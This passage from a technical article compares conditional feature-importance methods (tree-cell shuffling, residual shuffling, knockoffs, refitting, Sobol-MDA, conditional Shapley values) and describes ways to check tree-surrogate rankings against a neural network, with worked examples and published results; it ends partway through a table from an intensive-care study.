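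All these results assume that the replacements come from the exact conditional distribution. In practice, analysts have to estimate that distribution, using one of several methods.

### Shuffling within the cells of a tree

Strobl and colleagues proposed the first version for random forests in 2008. They pointed out that ordinary shuffling breaks a feature's connection with the outcome and with the other features at the same time, so a rise in error can come from either. Their method preserves most of the connection with the other features by shuffling only among similar cases. For each tree:

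1. Record the error on the out-of-bag cases.
2. Choose the features to hold roughly constant. In their simulation, these were the ones whose correlation with the feature of interest was at least 0.2.
3. Take every cut point that the tree uses on those features and extend it across the whole range of the data. This divides the cases into a grid of cells.
4. Shuffle the feature of interest within each cell and record the rise in error.

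The score is the average rise over all the trees. The method needs no extra model because the trees already supply the cut points.

But cases in the same cell are only roughly alike. Suppose the grid in the running example has a single cut, at zero. When we shuffle within each half, the blended surrogate's error-based scores are 0.32 for x1 and 0.16 for x2. The ignored feature, x2, still gets a third of the total importance, compared with 45 percent under ordinary shuffling. More cuts would bring its share closer to zero.

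A similar partial correction probably explains the results of Strobl and colleagues. They simulated twelve features, four of which were correlated with each other at 0.9. After the correction, two correlated features with a coefficient of 5 scored about the same as two independent features with coefficients of −5. Strobl and colleagues took this to mean that the scores now reflected the true pattern. But an exact conditional score for either correlated feature would have been only about 13 percent of an independent feature's score, because the other three correlated features account for 87 percent of its variance. The correlated features with small or zero coefficients still scored too high, though by less than before. The corrected scores therefore seem to fall somewhere between functional reliance and unique contribution.

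Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, found several faults in the original software. It held a feature constant if a statistical test of its association with the feature of interest gave a p-value below 0.8, so it also held about 80 percent of unrelated features constant. For two continuous features, the test could detect only straight-line relations and usually missed a perfect U-shaped one. The software also chose which features to hold constant once for the whole forest, which made the scores unstable across simulated datasets.

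Their revision makes the choice separately for each tree. It groups each feature's values by the tree's cut points, tests each pair of grouped features for any kind of association, and requires a p-value below 0.05 by default. On a dataset with 310 cases and over 100 features, the new software was on average more than ten times faster.

The user can change the threshold to make the score more or less conditional. At one extreme, the method holds nothing constant and gives the ordinary permutation score. At the other, it holds every other feature constant, and the cells may contain so few cases that shuffling changes almost nothing and all the scores approach zero. Debeer and Strobl recommend calculating the scores at several thresholds and comparing the rankings. In their simulations, conditioning on features with p-values above 0.2 lowered the scores without changing their pattern.

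A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the strength of the association. An analyst fitting a surrogate can have the network label hundreds of thousands of cases, and even a trivial correlation will then pass the threshold. It would make sense to set a minimum strength of association as well.

Conditioning on many features requires large cells so that each contains enough cases, but shuffling within large cells can again produce substantial extrapolation (*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, 2025).

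### Shuffling residuals

Another method replaces the grid with a regression. The analyst predicts the feature of interest from all the others, shuffles the residuals (the prediction errors) across cases, and adds them back to the predictions. This takes one regression per feature and works with any model, including the network itself.

The method is exact in the running example, where the residuals of x1 have the same distribution whatever x2 is. The residuals of incomes don't have this property. A regression might predict an income of 20,000 for one applicant and leave a residual of −30,000 for another, much richer one. Adding that residual to the first applicant's prediction gives an income of −10,000.

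Borgonovo and colleagues therefore transform the features before shuffling the residuals:

1. Replace each value of a feature with the value at the same rank on a standard bell curve. The median becomes 0, for example, and the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed feature from the other transformed features, using a regression that can follow curves.
3. Shuffle the residuals across cases and add them to the predictions.
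4. Convert the results back to the original scale by rank. No value can then fall outside the observed range.
5. Run the model on the new cases and calculate the rise in error.

The researchers prove that the new cases have the same distribution as the originals if the features follow a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that after step 1 the features jointly follow a multivariate normal distribution and their correlations fully describe how they are related. Each feature can have any distribution, but a relation between two features that is U-shaped, or strong only among low values, violates the assumption.

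They tested the method on the ten-feature simulation from the previous section, where x1 and x2 both have a coefficient of 1. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional scores of the neural network and the linear model nearly matched the true values. The random forest's scores varied more around them, which fits with its poorer predictions in that simulation. Restricting the shuffle avoids predictions far from the data but does not correct a model that fits poorly within the data. A tree surrogate with mediocre fidelity will probably have the same problem.

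This simulation used a Gaussian copula to generate the correlated features, so the assumption held by design. The Boston housing data are a harder test. For a linear regression with interactions, the score for the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72 with the new method. A knockoff method, which according to the paper should estimate the same quantity, gave 54, so at least one of these results must be badly wrong. Part of the reason may be that the share is zero in most districts, and ranks cannot turn so many tied values into a bell curve. The two methods differed by only about a third on the neural network's score for highway access.

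### Knockoffs

A *knockoff* is an artificial copy of a feature, made without using the outcome. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of income therefore has the same correlations with debts and credit limit as real income. Borgonovo and colleagues transform each feature to follow a bell curve, as before, then generate knockoffs on that scale and convert them back.

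If the network ignores a feature, replacing that feature with a valid knockoff gives an error-based score of zero on average, for the same reason as with a conditional draw. But if the network uses the feature, the score depends on how the analyst builds the knockoffs. In the running example, a knockoff of x1 must have a correlation of 0.9 with x2. If the analyst treats both features alike, the knockoff's correlation with x1 can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, so the network's score for x1 can be anywhere from 0.4 down to 0. Knockoffs are therefore better for detecting which features matter than for ranking them by importance.

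Watson and Wright's conditional predictive impact is a test of this kind. According to *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations*, it uses knockoffs to test whether a set of features improves a model's predictions once others are known, and it works with any type of model. *Semi-knockoffs* cites a proof that standard t-tests are invalid for conditional scores, because the variance vanishes when a feature has no effect.

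*xplainfi* offers other ways to draw replacements, including a Gaussian model and conditional inference trees, which can handle both numeric and categorical features. It also lets the analyst choose which features to condition on. Conditioning on none gives ordinary permutation importance, and conditioning on all the others gives the fully conditional score.

### Removing a feature and refitting

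An analyst can avoid estimating the conditional distribution by refitting the surrogate without the feature and measuring how much the error rises. The refits can use the network's recorded outputs, so the only extra computation is fitting the trees once per feature.

In the running example, the best surrogate without x1 has an error of 0.19 and the best one without x2 has an error of 0, so the scores are exactly half the network's conditional scores. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models fitted by least squares, removal and conditional replacement give the same scores, up to a constant factor and a small estimation error. Their proof also covers two variants that keep the number of features the same by replacing the feature with shuffled or conditional values before refitting. In their ten-feature simulation, all these methods gave similar rankings for forests, networks and linear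 models, and ranked x1 and x2 lower when they were correlated.

They also used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but quite low when they shuffled it and refitted the forest. The dataset also records how warm it feels, and that feature probably let the refitted forest predict almost as well without a useful temperature column.

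Refitting can reveal a poor surrogate. Suppose the original trees used only x2 and had an error of 0.19. If the analyst removes x2 and the new trees use x1 instead, the error falls to zero, so x2 gets a score of −0.19. A clearly negative score on fresh cases shows that the original surrogate missed something the network uses. Conditional replacement would not reveal this, since it scores both features at zero.

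The drawback is that the new trees can differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the missing feature. This matters most when there are many features and few cases.

### Removing a feature from a fitted forest

Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, developed *Sobol-MDA* to imitate refitting without growing new trees. It changes how each existing tree makes its predictions:

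1. Send the training cases and a held-out case down the tree. At any split on the removed feature, send them both ways, so that each case can reach several leaves.
2. Find the training cases that reach all the same leaves as the held-out case.
3. Average their outputs. This is the tree's prediction without the feature.
4. Combine these predictions across the forest and measure the rise in out-of-bag error, divided by the variance of the outputs.

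Bénard and colleagues prove that as the data grow, the score approaches the share of output variance that the model loses without the feature. The proof requires small changes to how the trees grow, such as occasionally splitting on a random feature, and a strict limit on the number of leaves. The time to compute the score does not depend on the number of features, whereas the time for refitting grows with the square of that number.

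In one simulation, Bénard and colleagues generated 1,000 cases with 200 features in five independent groups of 40. Features in the same group had correlations of 0.8, and only one feature in each group affected the outcome. Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features as the top five in 90 percent of runs. Permutation importance did so in 33 percent when calculated for the whole forest and never when calculated tree by tree. A refitting method also never succeeded. Bénard and colleagues attribute its failure to noisy scores caused by repeatedly splitting the data, so the result does not show that refitting fails in general.

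When the surrogate is poor, Sobol-MDA can give a different score from refitting, because it can use only the splits in the original trees. If all the trees split only on x2, removing x2 leaves no splits, and the forest predicts the average output for every input. Its error rises from 0.19 to 1, so x2 gets a score of 0.81 even though the network ignores it. For the same surrogate, conditional replacement gives x2 a score of zero, and refitting gives it a negative score.

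### The cost for audits

Conditional methods can give a low score to a feature the network uses heavily. In the bank example, they would rank income below loan length, just as the unique contributions did.

The effect is larger when the correlation is stronger. In the ten-feature simulation of Borgonovo and colleagues, the true conditional score of x1 is only 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9. This ranks x1 below x7, an independent feature that scores 0.0438, even though x7's coefficient of 0.5 is half that of x1. (The score for x7 was 0.0417 without correlation and should not have changed, so the slight rise is presumably estimation error.) Estimating the conditional score more accurately would not fix the ranking, because these are the values being estimated.

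For the network in the running example, the score for x1 is 2(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between x1 and x2. When ρ is 0.99 the score is 0.04, and when x2 is an exact copy of x1 it is zero. A developer could therefore make a sensitive feature look unimportant by adding a near-copy of it to the network's inputs, even if the network never used the copy. An auditor who relied on conditional scores would need to look for such copies.

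Hooker and Mentch suggest correcting for this by dividing each score by the variance in the feature that the other features leave unexplained. For the network, 0.38 divided by 0.19 gives 2, the score under ordinary shuffling. But the correction is exact only for linear models, and it magnifies estimation error when very little variance is left unexplained.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried a score based on small steps. They divided a feature's range into intervals, moved cases across an interval, and averaged the squared ratio of the change in output to the interval's width. The score gave x1 and x2 the same importance as the independent features with the same coefficient, while keeping the new cases close to real ones. This result is more useful for an audit of functional reliance, although the score depends on the choice of intervals. The score would suit a smooth network better than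 a tree surrogate, because a tree's output jumps at each split, and the ratio for a jump grows as the interval gets narrower.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

A joint permutation score, like a group total of split gains, avoids dividing credit between correlated features. The analyst replaces one applicant's values for all the features in the group with another applicant's, which keeps the relations among those features intact. If the group is independent of the remaining features, this creates no unusual combinations.

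Suppose a network outputs x1 + x2 + 0.5x3, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9 and x3 is independent of both. The conditional scores are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.5, which puts x3 first. Replacing x1 and x2 together gives a score of 7.6, about fifteen times the score for x3. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know for importance hidden in this way is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then refit. They point out that the joint score can't be calculated from the separate ones.

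Group scores are also more reliable when the surrogate uses a substitute feature. In the running example, the group score for x1 and x2 is 2 for the network, 1.9 for the blended surrogate and 1.62 for the surrogate that uses only x2. All three correctly show that the pair matters a great deal. Like the split totals, they do not show which of the two features the network uses, which is a serious gap if one is a protected characteristic.

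Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, use groups in a different way. They want to score each feature without interference from those correlated with it. In June 2026 they proposed two methods:

- For each feature, find the others that are correlated with it among cases with the same outcome. Remove these, then fit one forest with the feature and another without it. The difference in accuracy is the feature's importance.
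- Divide all the features into separate groups by clustering them on the same correlations. To score a feature, remove its whole group, add back only that feature, and measure the gain in accuracy.

They remove features rather than shuffle them because a forest rarely splits on noise when only one column is shuffled, but does so more often when several are. In their tests, accuracy was noticeably lower with three or more shuffled columns than with the same columns removed.

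On a dataset of seven wheat kernel measurements, the first method substantially raised the importance of area, perimeter and groove length. Compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter, rose from nearly zero to a small positive score. The second method left groove length unchanged because the clustering put it in a different group from area and perimeter. The researchers judged the corrections by what they know about wheat seeds, so the example does not establish that the scores are right.

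Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach slightly overestimates importance, because removing features also removes some additional information. For an audit, the error can be much larger. In the running example, scoring x2 means removing x1 first. A forest with x2 then reaches an R² of 0.81, and one without it reaches 0, so x2 gets a score of 0.81 even though the network ignores it. This score is a reasonable measure of how well x2 predicts the output by itself, but not of whether the network uses x2.

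The method also needs adapting for a network with numerical outputs. In the running example, x1 does not vary among cases with exactly the same output, so its correlation with x2 is undefined. The analyst could group the outputs first. Among cases with an output above zero, for example, the correlation is 0.78.

### The same choice in Shapley scores for trees

The two versions of Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared differ in the same way. Both average what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could become known. The marginal version, which breaks correlations, fills in the unknown features with values from other cases, regardless of the known features. The conditional version, which preserves correlations, fills them in with values that are plausible given the known features.

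In the running example, conditional Shapley values can credit x2 even though the network ignores it. x2 predicts 81 percent of the variance in the output if it becomes known first, but adds nothing once x1 is known. Averaging the two orders gives x2 40.5 percent of the credit and x1 the remaining 59.5 percent. Marginal Shapley values give all the credit to x1, because changing x2 never changes the network's output.

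Conditional permutation and conditional Shapley values can be confusing to compare because they treat features the network ignores differently. Conditional permutation changes one feature while all the others are known, so an ignored feature gets zero importance. A conditional Shapley value also includes cases where other features are unknown, and an ignored feature can get credit in those cases because it carries information about the missing ones.

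*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) tested conditional and marginal importance on the function 2x1 + x3, where x1 had a correlation of 0.8 with an unused feature, x2. The true conditional importance of x2 was 1.28, and its true marginal importance was zero. In 60 simulated datasets, the conditional method found x2 significant every time, while the marginal method did so in 5 percent, as expected by chance. Gnasso considers neither version wrong, since they answer different questions.

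Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, favour the conditional version, arguing that it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard rules of probability. This is a good argument if the model's output is meant to represent what someone should predict from partial information, but an auditor who asks how the network's formula responds to its inputs is not making such a prediction.

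Strong correlation also makes conditional Shapley values hard to estimate. At a correlation of 0.9, Gnasso's 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 73 percent of the time for one correlated feature and 68 percent for the other. More data did not help, so Gnasso recommends reporting a group score for features correlated at about 0.9 or more.

TreeSHAP, the standard software for calculating Shapley values from tree ensembles, offers a marginal option and a path-dependent one. According to Gnasso, recent versions use the marginal option by default. With the path-dependent option, a case follows both branches at any split on an unknown feature, and the software weights them by the number of training cases that took each. Bénard and colleagues explain that these weights are correct only if the features are independent. When features are correlated, the path-dependent scores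 are therefore biased estimates of the conditional ones.

Even marginal Shapley values, when computed on a surrogate, describe only how the trees use each feature. The blended surrogate weights x1 and x2 equally, so marginal Shapley values of its outputs give both the same importance. The usual calculation does not compare the trees' predictions with the network's outputs, so it cannot correct the ranking as the error-based conditional score does.

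## Checking the ranking against the network itself

An analyst who can run a network on thousands of cases to train a surrogate can usually also change one applicant's income, run the network again and see whether the output changes. This tests functional reliance directly, so it is fair to object that the surrogate is unnecessary. There are three replies to this objection.

The first reply is that checking the network directly takes too many queries, which is usually a weak objection. Suppose a network has 20 features and the analyst uses it to label 10,000 cases for fitting the surrogate. Shuffling each feature in turn across 500 cases also takes 10,000 queries, and 500 cases are often enough to separate features that matter a lot from those that hardly matter. The number of queries becomes a real obstacle when the analyst needs precise scores from a model behind a paid service, or an explanation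 for each of many applicants.

The second reply is that some analysts, like Fisher and colleagues with the COMPAS scores, have only a log of past inputs and outputs.

The third is that the interesting features, such as the essay properties Hemenway and Wolfe gave their forests, may not be inputs to the network. Nobody can lengthen an essay's sentences while keeping its other 60 measured properties fixed, because any rewriting changes several of them.

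The checks below start with those that need only recorded outputs and end with one that needs the network's weights.

### Comparing surrogates with each other

An analyst who has only a log can refit the surrogate with other random seeds and other kinds of model, then compare the rankings. Saves and colleagues measure agreement using *normalized discounted cumulative gain*. The analyst treats one model's importance values as correct and adds them up in the order of the other model's ranking, giving less weight to lower places. Dividing by the highest possible total gives a score of 1 for a perfect match. The score depends on which model the analyst treats as correct.

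This score penalizes ranking mistakes only lightly. In the bank example, the network's functional reliance is 1 for income, 0.7 for loan length and 0 for the debt ratio. With the usual logarithmic discount, a ranking that puts the unused debt ratio second still scores 0.94, and one that puts it first scores 0.68. Checking the top few features by name as well is safer.

Surrogates can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they all learn from the same data. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) shows this for a simulator of human physiology with seven inputs. The simulator is not a neural network, but an analyst can query it in the same way. The study used a Morris design, a standard method for testing simulators, which starts from one combination of inputs and changes them one at a time to measure directly how far each input moves the output. It also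 fitted a random forest to the same runs and ranked the inputs by SHAP.

The forest's out-of-bag R² was between 0.949 and 0.9998 for the six outputs, but its three most important inputs matched those from the direct changes in only 23 of 48 comparisons. This figure was stable across three forest seeds, so comparing seeds alone would not have revealed the disagreement.

Some of the disagreement came from using one forest for the whole dataset. The 48 comparisons covered eight subsets of the runs. The forest's top three hardly varied between subsets, with only nine different sets in total, while the direct changes gave 25. SHAP and the Morris design also measure different things, so even a perfect surrogate might not have matched in every comparison.

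The out-of-bag figures were also too high. Neighbouring runs in the design differ in only one input, so a held-out run nearly always had a near-copy among the training runs. The study therefore held out whole sequences of runs as well. Training a surrogate on real applicants plus copies of them with one feature changed creates the same problem. Each applicant and all of their copies should go into the same set, either training or test.

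Another option is to compare the surrogate's ranking with an explanation computed from the network by some other method, but disagreements between the two are hard to interpret. Harris and Grzes, in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained forests and small networks separately on the same labels. They scored the forests by how often the trees split on each feature along a case's path. They scored the networks once by the slope of the output with respect to each feature and once by *layerwise relevance propagation*, which traces an output back through the network's weights.

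When a single feature decided the class, the forests identified it and the slopes nearly always did, but relevance propagation did so less reliably. When all the features were noise, the forests wrongly rated some as more important than others. Harris and Grzes attribute this to a tree having to split on something. With 6 or 12 noise features, both network methods correctly rated them all about equally.

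On real data, agreement between the forest and network rankings depended on the dataset, and similar accuracy did not guarantee it. For 170 glaucoma patients with 66 features, the two rankings correlated little overall but agreed much better on the top five features. The forests and networks were separate models with separate importance scores, so a disagreement could come from the models or from the scores. An analyst checking a surrogate can rule out the scores as a cause by applying the same one to the surrogate and the network.

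Comparing outputs is a weaker check still. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021) fitted a forest to a network's predicted classes and calculated how much each feature contributed to each of the forest's predictions. They trusted the explanation of a case if the class implied by these contributions matched the network's class, which happened in more than 80 percent of cases for accurate networks. But if the network in the running example approves everyone with x1 above zero, and the surrogate approves everyone with x2 above zero, the two agree on 86 percent of cases, and in all of those the surrogate's explanation is based on the wrong feature.

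### Changing features in the network

If the analyst can query the network, a direct test takes little work:

1. Choose a few hundred real cases and record the network's outputs.
2. Give each case another case's value of the top-ranked feature, leave everything else alone, and run the network again.
3. Average the squared changes in the output. This is the network's own prediction-change score for that feature.
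4. Do the same for the bottom-ranked feature and for any feature closely correlated with one near the top.

In the running example, the surrogate 0.9x2 ranks x2 first and x1 last. Shuffling x2 does not change the network's output, while shuffling x1 gives a score of 2, so the test shows that the ranking is wrong. The blended surrogate's error is harder to detect because it correctly ranks x1 first but gives x2 45 percent of the total permutation importance. To notice this, the analyst has to compare the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

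Checking the features at the bottom of the ranking is as important as checking those at the top, especially when a bank wants to show that its network does not use a protected characteristic. The network uses a feature if replacing its value alone changes even one output. If 3,000 randomly chosen replacements change no outputs, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such replacements would.

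A trained network will rarely pass so cleanly, because training usually leaves small weights on features that correlate with useful ones, so nearly every output will change a little. I expect most arguments about this test to be over how large a change counts, so the analyst should decide that beforehand. One sensible threshold is a change large enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that substitute for each other in the network. Suppose a network approves an applicant if either of two records confirms their income. When both records confirm it, changing either one alone doesn't affect the decision, although the network relies on the pair. The analyst should therefore also change related features together.

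### Using the trees as a first estimate

When queries to the network must be limited, a tree surrogate can reduce the number needed without determining the final estimate alone. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use trees to make a first estimate and then correct it with the network's own outputs.

Their method explains one prediction at a time. Each feature has an on/off switch, as in the masked-input surrogates described earlier, and Witter and colleagues call the reference applicant the baseline. Let v(S) be the network's output when only the features in the set S are switched on. Let g be a tree ensemble fitted to v. The Shapley value φ of feature i then splits into two parts:

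$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v-g)$$

The analyst can calculate the first part exactly from the trees, without querying the network again. The second part is the Shapley value of the trees' error, which the analyst estimates by comparing the trees with the network on a sample of switch settings.

The applicant from before has x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1.2, and the baseline is zero for both. The network outputs x1, so the correct Shapley values are 1.5 and 0. A surrogate that behaves like 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 has Shapley values of 0.75 and 0.6. Its error, the network's output minus the surrogate's, is 0.75 when only x1 takes the applicant's value, −0.6 when only x2 does, and 0.15 when both do. The Shapley values of this error are 0.75 and −0.6. Adding them to the surrogate's values gives the correct 1.5 and 0, even though the surrogate attributed nearly half of its output to x2, which doesn't affect the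 network's output.

The correction has to come from switch settings that the trees have not seen. Trees fit their training cases closely, so their errors there are too small, and a correction based on them would leave the estimate too close to the surrogate's own values. Witter and colleagues avoid this by *cross-fitting*:

1. Draw a sample of switch settings, run the network on each, and divide the results into ten parts.
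2. Fit trees to nine of the parts and calculate the trees' Shapley values.
3. Use the remaining part to estimate the Shapley values of the trees' error, and add them.
4. Repeat until each part has served once for the correction, then average the ten answers.

The result is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the network's true Shapley values however badly the trees fit. A poor fit does make each estimate noisier, so the analyst needs more queries. An ordinary surrogate ranking is wrong when the surrogate fits poorly, and more computation on the surrogate does not correct it.

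Witter and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with 40 queries per feature, or 800 for a network with 20 features. They measured squared error relative to the size of the true values.

| Method | Mean relative squared error | Compared with the corrected trees |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected trees | 0.000135 | |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000457 | 3.4 times as high |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000876 | 6.5 times as high |
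| Permutation SHAP | 0.00148 | 11 times as high |

These are squared errors, so in ordinary units the improvement is 1.8 to 3.3 times. The typical error falls from about 2 percent with Leverage SHAP, the best earlier method, to about 1 percent. The corrected trees had the lowest mean error on seven of the eight datasets. With very few queries, the trees have too little training data, and Kernel SHAP does better.

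Skipping the cross-fitting makes the tree version 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error is typically 1.8 times as large. Witter and colleagues recommend doing so only when running time matters most.

The researchers used neural networks as targets only for datasets with fewer than 30 features, where they could check every combination of features switched on or off. For larger datasets they used random forests, whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. Trees presumably copy a forest more easily than they copy a network, so the results for large datasets may somewhat overstate how well the method would work on networks.

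Substituting the baseline's values has the same drawbacks here as in masked-input surrogates, even when the estimates are unbiased. It creates inputs unlike the data, and the result depends on the choice of baseline. For example, if an applicant's income equals the baseline income, income gets a Shapley value of zero however heavily the network uses it.

The same correction works for the simpler prediction-change score. The analyst first calculates the surrogate's score on a very large set of cases, without querying the network. Then, on a smaller set that the surrogate has not seen, they shuffle the feature's values for both models, subtract the surrogate's squared change in prediction from the network's, and average the differences. Adding this average to the surrogate's score gives an unbiased estimate of the network's score. For x2 and the blended surrogate, the surrogate's score is 0.5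 and the correction averages −0.5, so the corrected score averages zero.

### Planting a known dependence

These tests show what a particular network relies on. To find out whether a surrogate procedure can be trusted when no such test is possible, the analyst can run it on a network for which they already know the correct ranking.

In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 cases in which one feature, x1, determined a yes-or-no label and a second feature, x2, had no effect on it. They then fitted a random forest with at most two levels of splits. The forest classified the test cases perfectly, but it gave x2 an importance score of 0.16 out of 1 when the features were independent, 0.39 when their correlation was 0.9, and 0.51 when they were perfectly correlated. A single decision tree gave x2 a score of zero at all three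 correlations.

This experiment did not include a network, but a network that had learned the rule perfectly would output exactly the labels without noise. An analyst who fitted a surrogate forest to that network's decisions with the same settings would therefore get the same scores as this forest. The score of 0.39 is above the minimum of 0.26 calculated earlier for a similar forest with a numerical output.

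Very small trees may explain most of the 0.16 score for the independent feature, x2. If each split considers one of the two features at random, one tree in eight never considers x1. Some software, including scikit-learn, rescales each tree's scores to add up to 1 before averaging. In such a tree, x2 then scores 1, however little the splits improve the predictions, and this alone would produce an average score of about 0.125. Using deeper trees, or considering both features at every split, should remove this effect.

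Ayad and colleagues set x2's correct importance equal to its correlation with x1, because x2 is indirectly related to the label. By that standard, x2's score of 0.39 at a correlation of 0.9 is too low. If the score is meant to measure functional reliance, however, it should be zero.

The other half comes from Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*. They trained a small network on the function 4x0 + x1 + 0.001x2, which it learned almost perfectly. They then scored each feature's importance using the network itself rather than a surrogate, with their own measure (explained below) and two based on Shapley values. *Shapley effects* measure how sensitive the model's output is to each feature, and *SAGE* measures how much each feature adds to predictive accuracy. All three measures ranked the features correctly.

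Monke and colleagues' measure was about four times as high for x0 as for x1, which matches the ratio of the coefficients, while the Shapley effects were about 17 times as high. A variance-based measure squares the coefficients, so it should give a ratio of 16 if the features have equal spread. The Shapley effects therefore seem to have been about right for what they measure, although Monke and colleagues consider the larger ratio a misrepresentation.

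To test a surrogate procedure from start to finish, an analyst can combine the two halves:

1. Keep the real table of features, so that the correlations and the numbers of distinct values stay realistic.
2. Choose one feature to plant and another, correlated with it, as a decoy. A yes-or-no feature with a many-valued decoy tests both known biases at once.
3. Make an artificial outcome from the planted feature and train a network like the target network on it. Fix the decoy's weights in the first layer at zero, so that the network cannot use it.
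4. Fit the surrogate and rank the features with exactly the settings of the real audit.
5. Record how much importance the decoy receives, and repeat with other pairs.

Without the fixed weights in step 3, the network might learn to use the decoy a little, and the analyst would mistake the surrogate's correct ranking for an error. Failing this test is strong evidence against the settings, but passing it is weaker evidence for them, because a network that depends on one feature is easier to copy than one that combines twenty.

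### Rewriting the network as an exact tree

An analyst who has the network's weights can avoid the fidelity problem altogether for many networks. *RENTT*, a method from Monke and colleagues, rewrites the network as a single decision tree with the same outputs. The method doesn't learn the tree from examples, so the tree isn't a surrogate in the sense used here.

It works because many modern networks use simple functions. The most common one, ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given applicant. Once we know which units are on, we can write the whole network as one weighted sum of the features for that applicant.

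The tree tests the units one after another. Each test checks whether a weighted sum of several features, such as 0.3 times income minus 0.8 times debt, is positive. Each leaf holds the weighted sum that the network applies to the applicants who reach it. Monke and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of x, and the weights were −1 for negative values and 1 for positive ones, as expected.

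Such a tree is too complicated to read, so they summarise it with two measures. A feature's *effect* is its weight in a leaf, and its *contribution* is that weight multiplied by the feature's value. For a global score, they average the size of the contribution within each leaf and then across the leaves.

In the running example, x2 has a weight of zero everywhere, so RENTT correctly gives it no importance. But both summaries have quirks that can affect a ranking:

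- Positive and negative effects cancel in the global average. For the absolute-value network, the average effect of x is zero, although the output depends on nothing else.
- A contribution depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.1. Recording it as 1 minus its value raises the average to 0.9, so its contribution becomes nine times as large in a network adjusted to give the same outputs.
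- Every leaf has equal weight in the global score, whether one applicant reaches it or ten thousand do.

Monke and colleagues compared the ranking by contribution with the rankings from Shapley effects and SAGE on the same networks. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 when there is no systematic agreement, and negative when the rankings tend to disagree.

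| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Agreement with Shapley effects | Agreement with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes, classification | 169 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes, regression | 201 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Wine Quality | 68 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Iris | 114 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| California Housing | 159 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Car Evaluation | 398 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forest Cover Type | 7,638,684 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

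Monke and colleagues take RENTT as the ground truth and conclude that the other methods fail to reproduce it. The figures only weakly support that conclusion. None of these rankings came from a surrogate, and each method defines importance differently, so they could all describe the network correctly and still disagree.

The comparison also ranks the scores by signed value rather than absolute value. In the Car Evaluation data, the safety rating's contribution of −3.47 is the third largest of six in absolute value, but it ranks last because it is negative. Ranking RENTT's published scores by absolute value raises the agreement with Shapley effects on this dataset from 0.005 to about 0.42, but lowers it on the diabetes classification data from 0.98 to about 0.49. The pattern of five good matches and three bad ones therefore depends partly on the choice to rank by signed value.

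Network size is the main practical limit. Most of these networks had only 12 hidden units. The one for Forest Cover Type had 96, and its tree needed more than seven million nodes. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes to convert and need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. Their software handles only fully connected networks, and the tree is an approximation for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

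To keep the trees manageable, RENTT builds only the branches that cases in the data use. The tree then matches the network on all of those cases, but a new case can need a branch that is missing. Monke and colleagues applied the Shapley-based methods to each network and to its tree, which should have given nearly the same scores. On most datasets the scores differed by less than 20 percent, but on Forest Cover Type they differed by 321 percent for Shapley effects and 141 percent for SAGE. The missing branches are a likely cause, because these methods create new cases by mixing feature values from different ones. If so, a tree that matches the network on every case in the data can still get very different importance scores from methods that use cases outside the data.

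## Two published uses examined: intensive-care prediction and essay scoring

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015) produced an early ranking of this kind in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*. They trained deep networks on the records of 398 children with acute lung injury from a children's intensive-care unit, then fitted boosted trees to the networks' outputs and ranked the features by split-based importance. Of the features, 27 were static, such as demographics and admission diagnoses, and the rest came from 21 measurements recorded daily over the first four days on a ventilator. One task was to predict which children would die within 60 days, as 20 percent did.

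In their 2021 patent, *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Mining and Predictive Modeling of Health Care*, Liu, Che and Purushotham describe a later version that uses a newer type of network and the same patients. They also trained boosted trees directly on the actual deaths. The five highest-scoring features in each case are listed below, with scores that add up to 1 over all features.

| Rank | Trees fitted to a network | Trees fitted to actual deaths |
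|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base excess, day 0 (0.043) | Blood oxygen, day 2 (0.054) |
| 2 | Change in PF ratio, day 1 (0.043) | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.051) |
| 3 | Blood pH, day 1 (0.039) | Base excess, day 1 (0.035) |
| 4 | PF ratio, day 0 (0.032) | Inhaled oxygen, day 3 (0.034) |
| 5 | Mean airway pressure, day 1 (0.031) | PF ratio, day 0 (0.032) |

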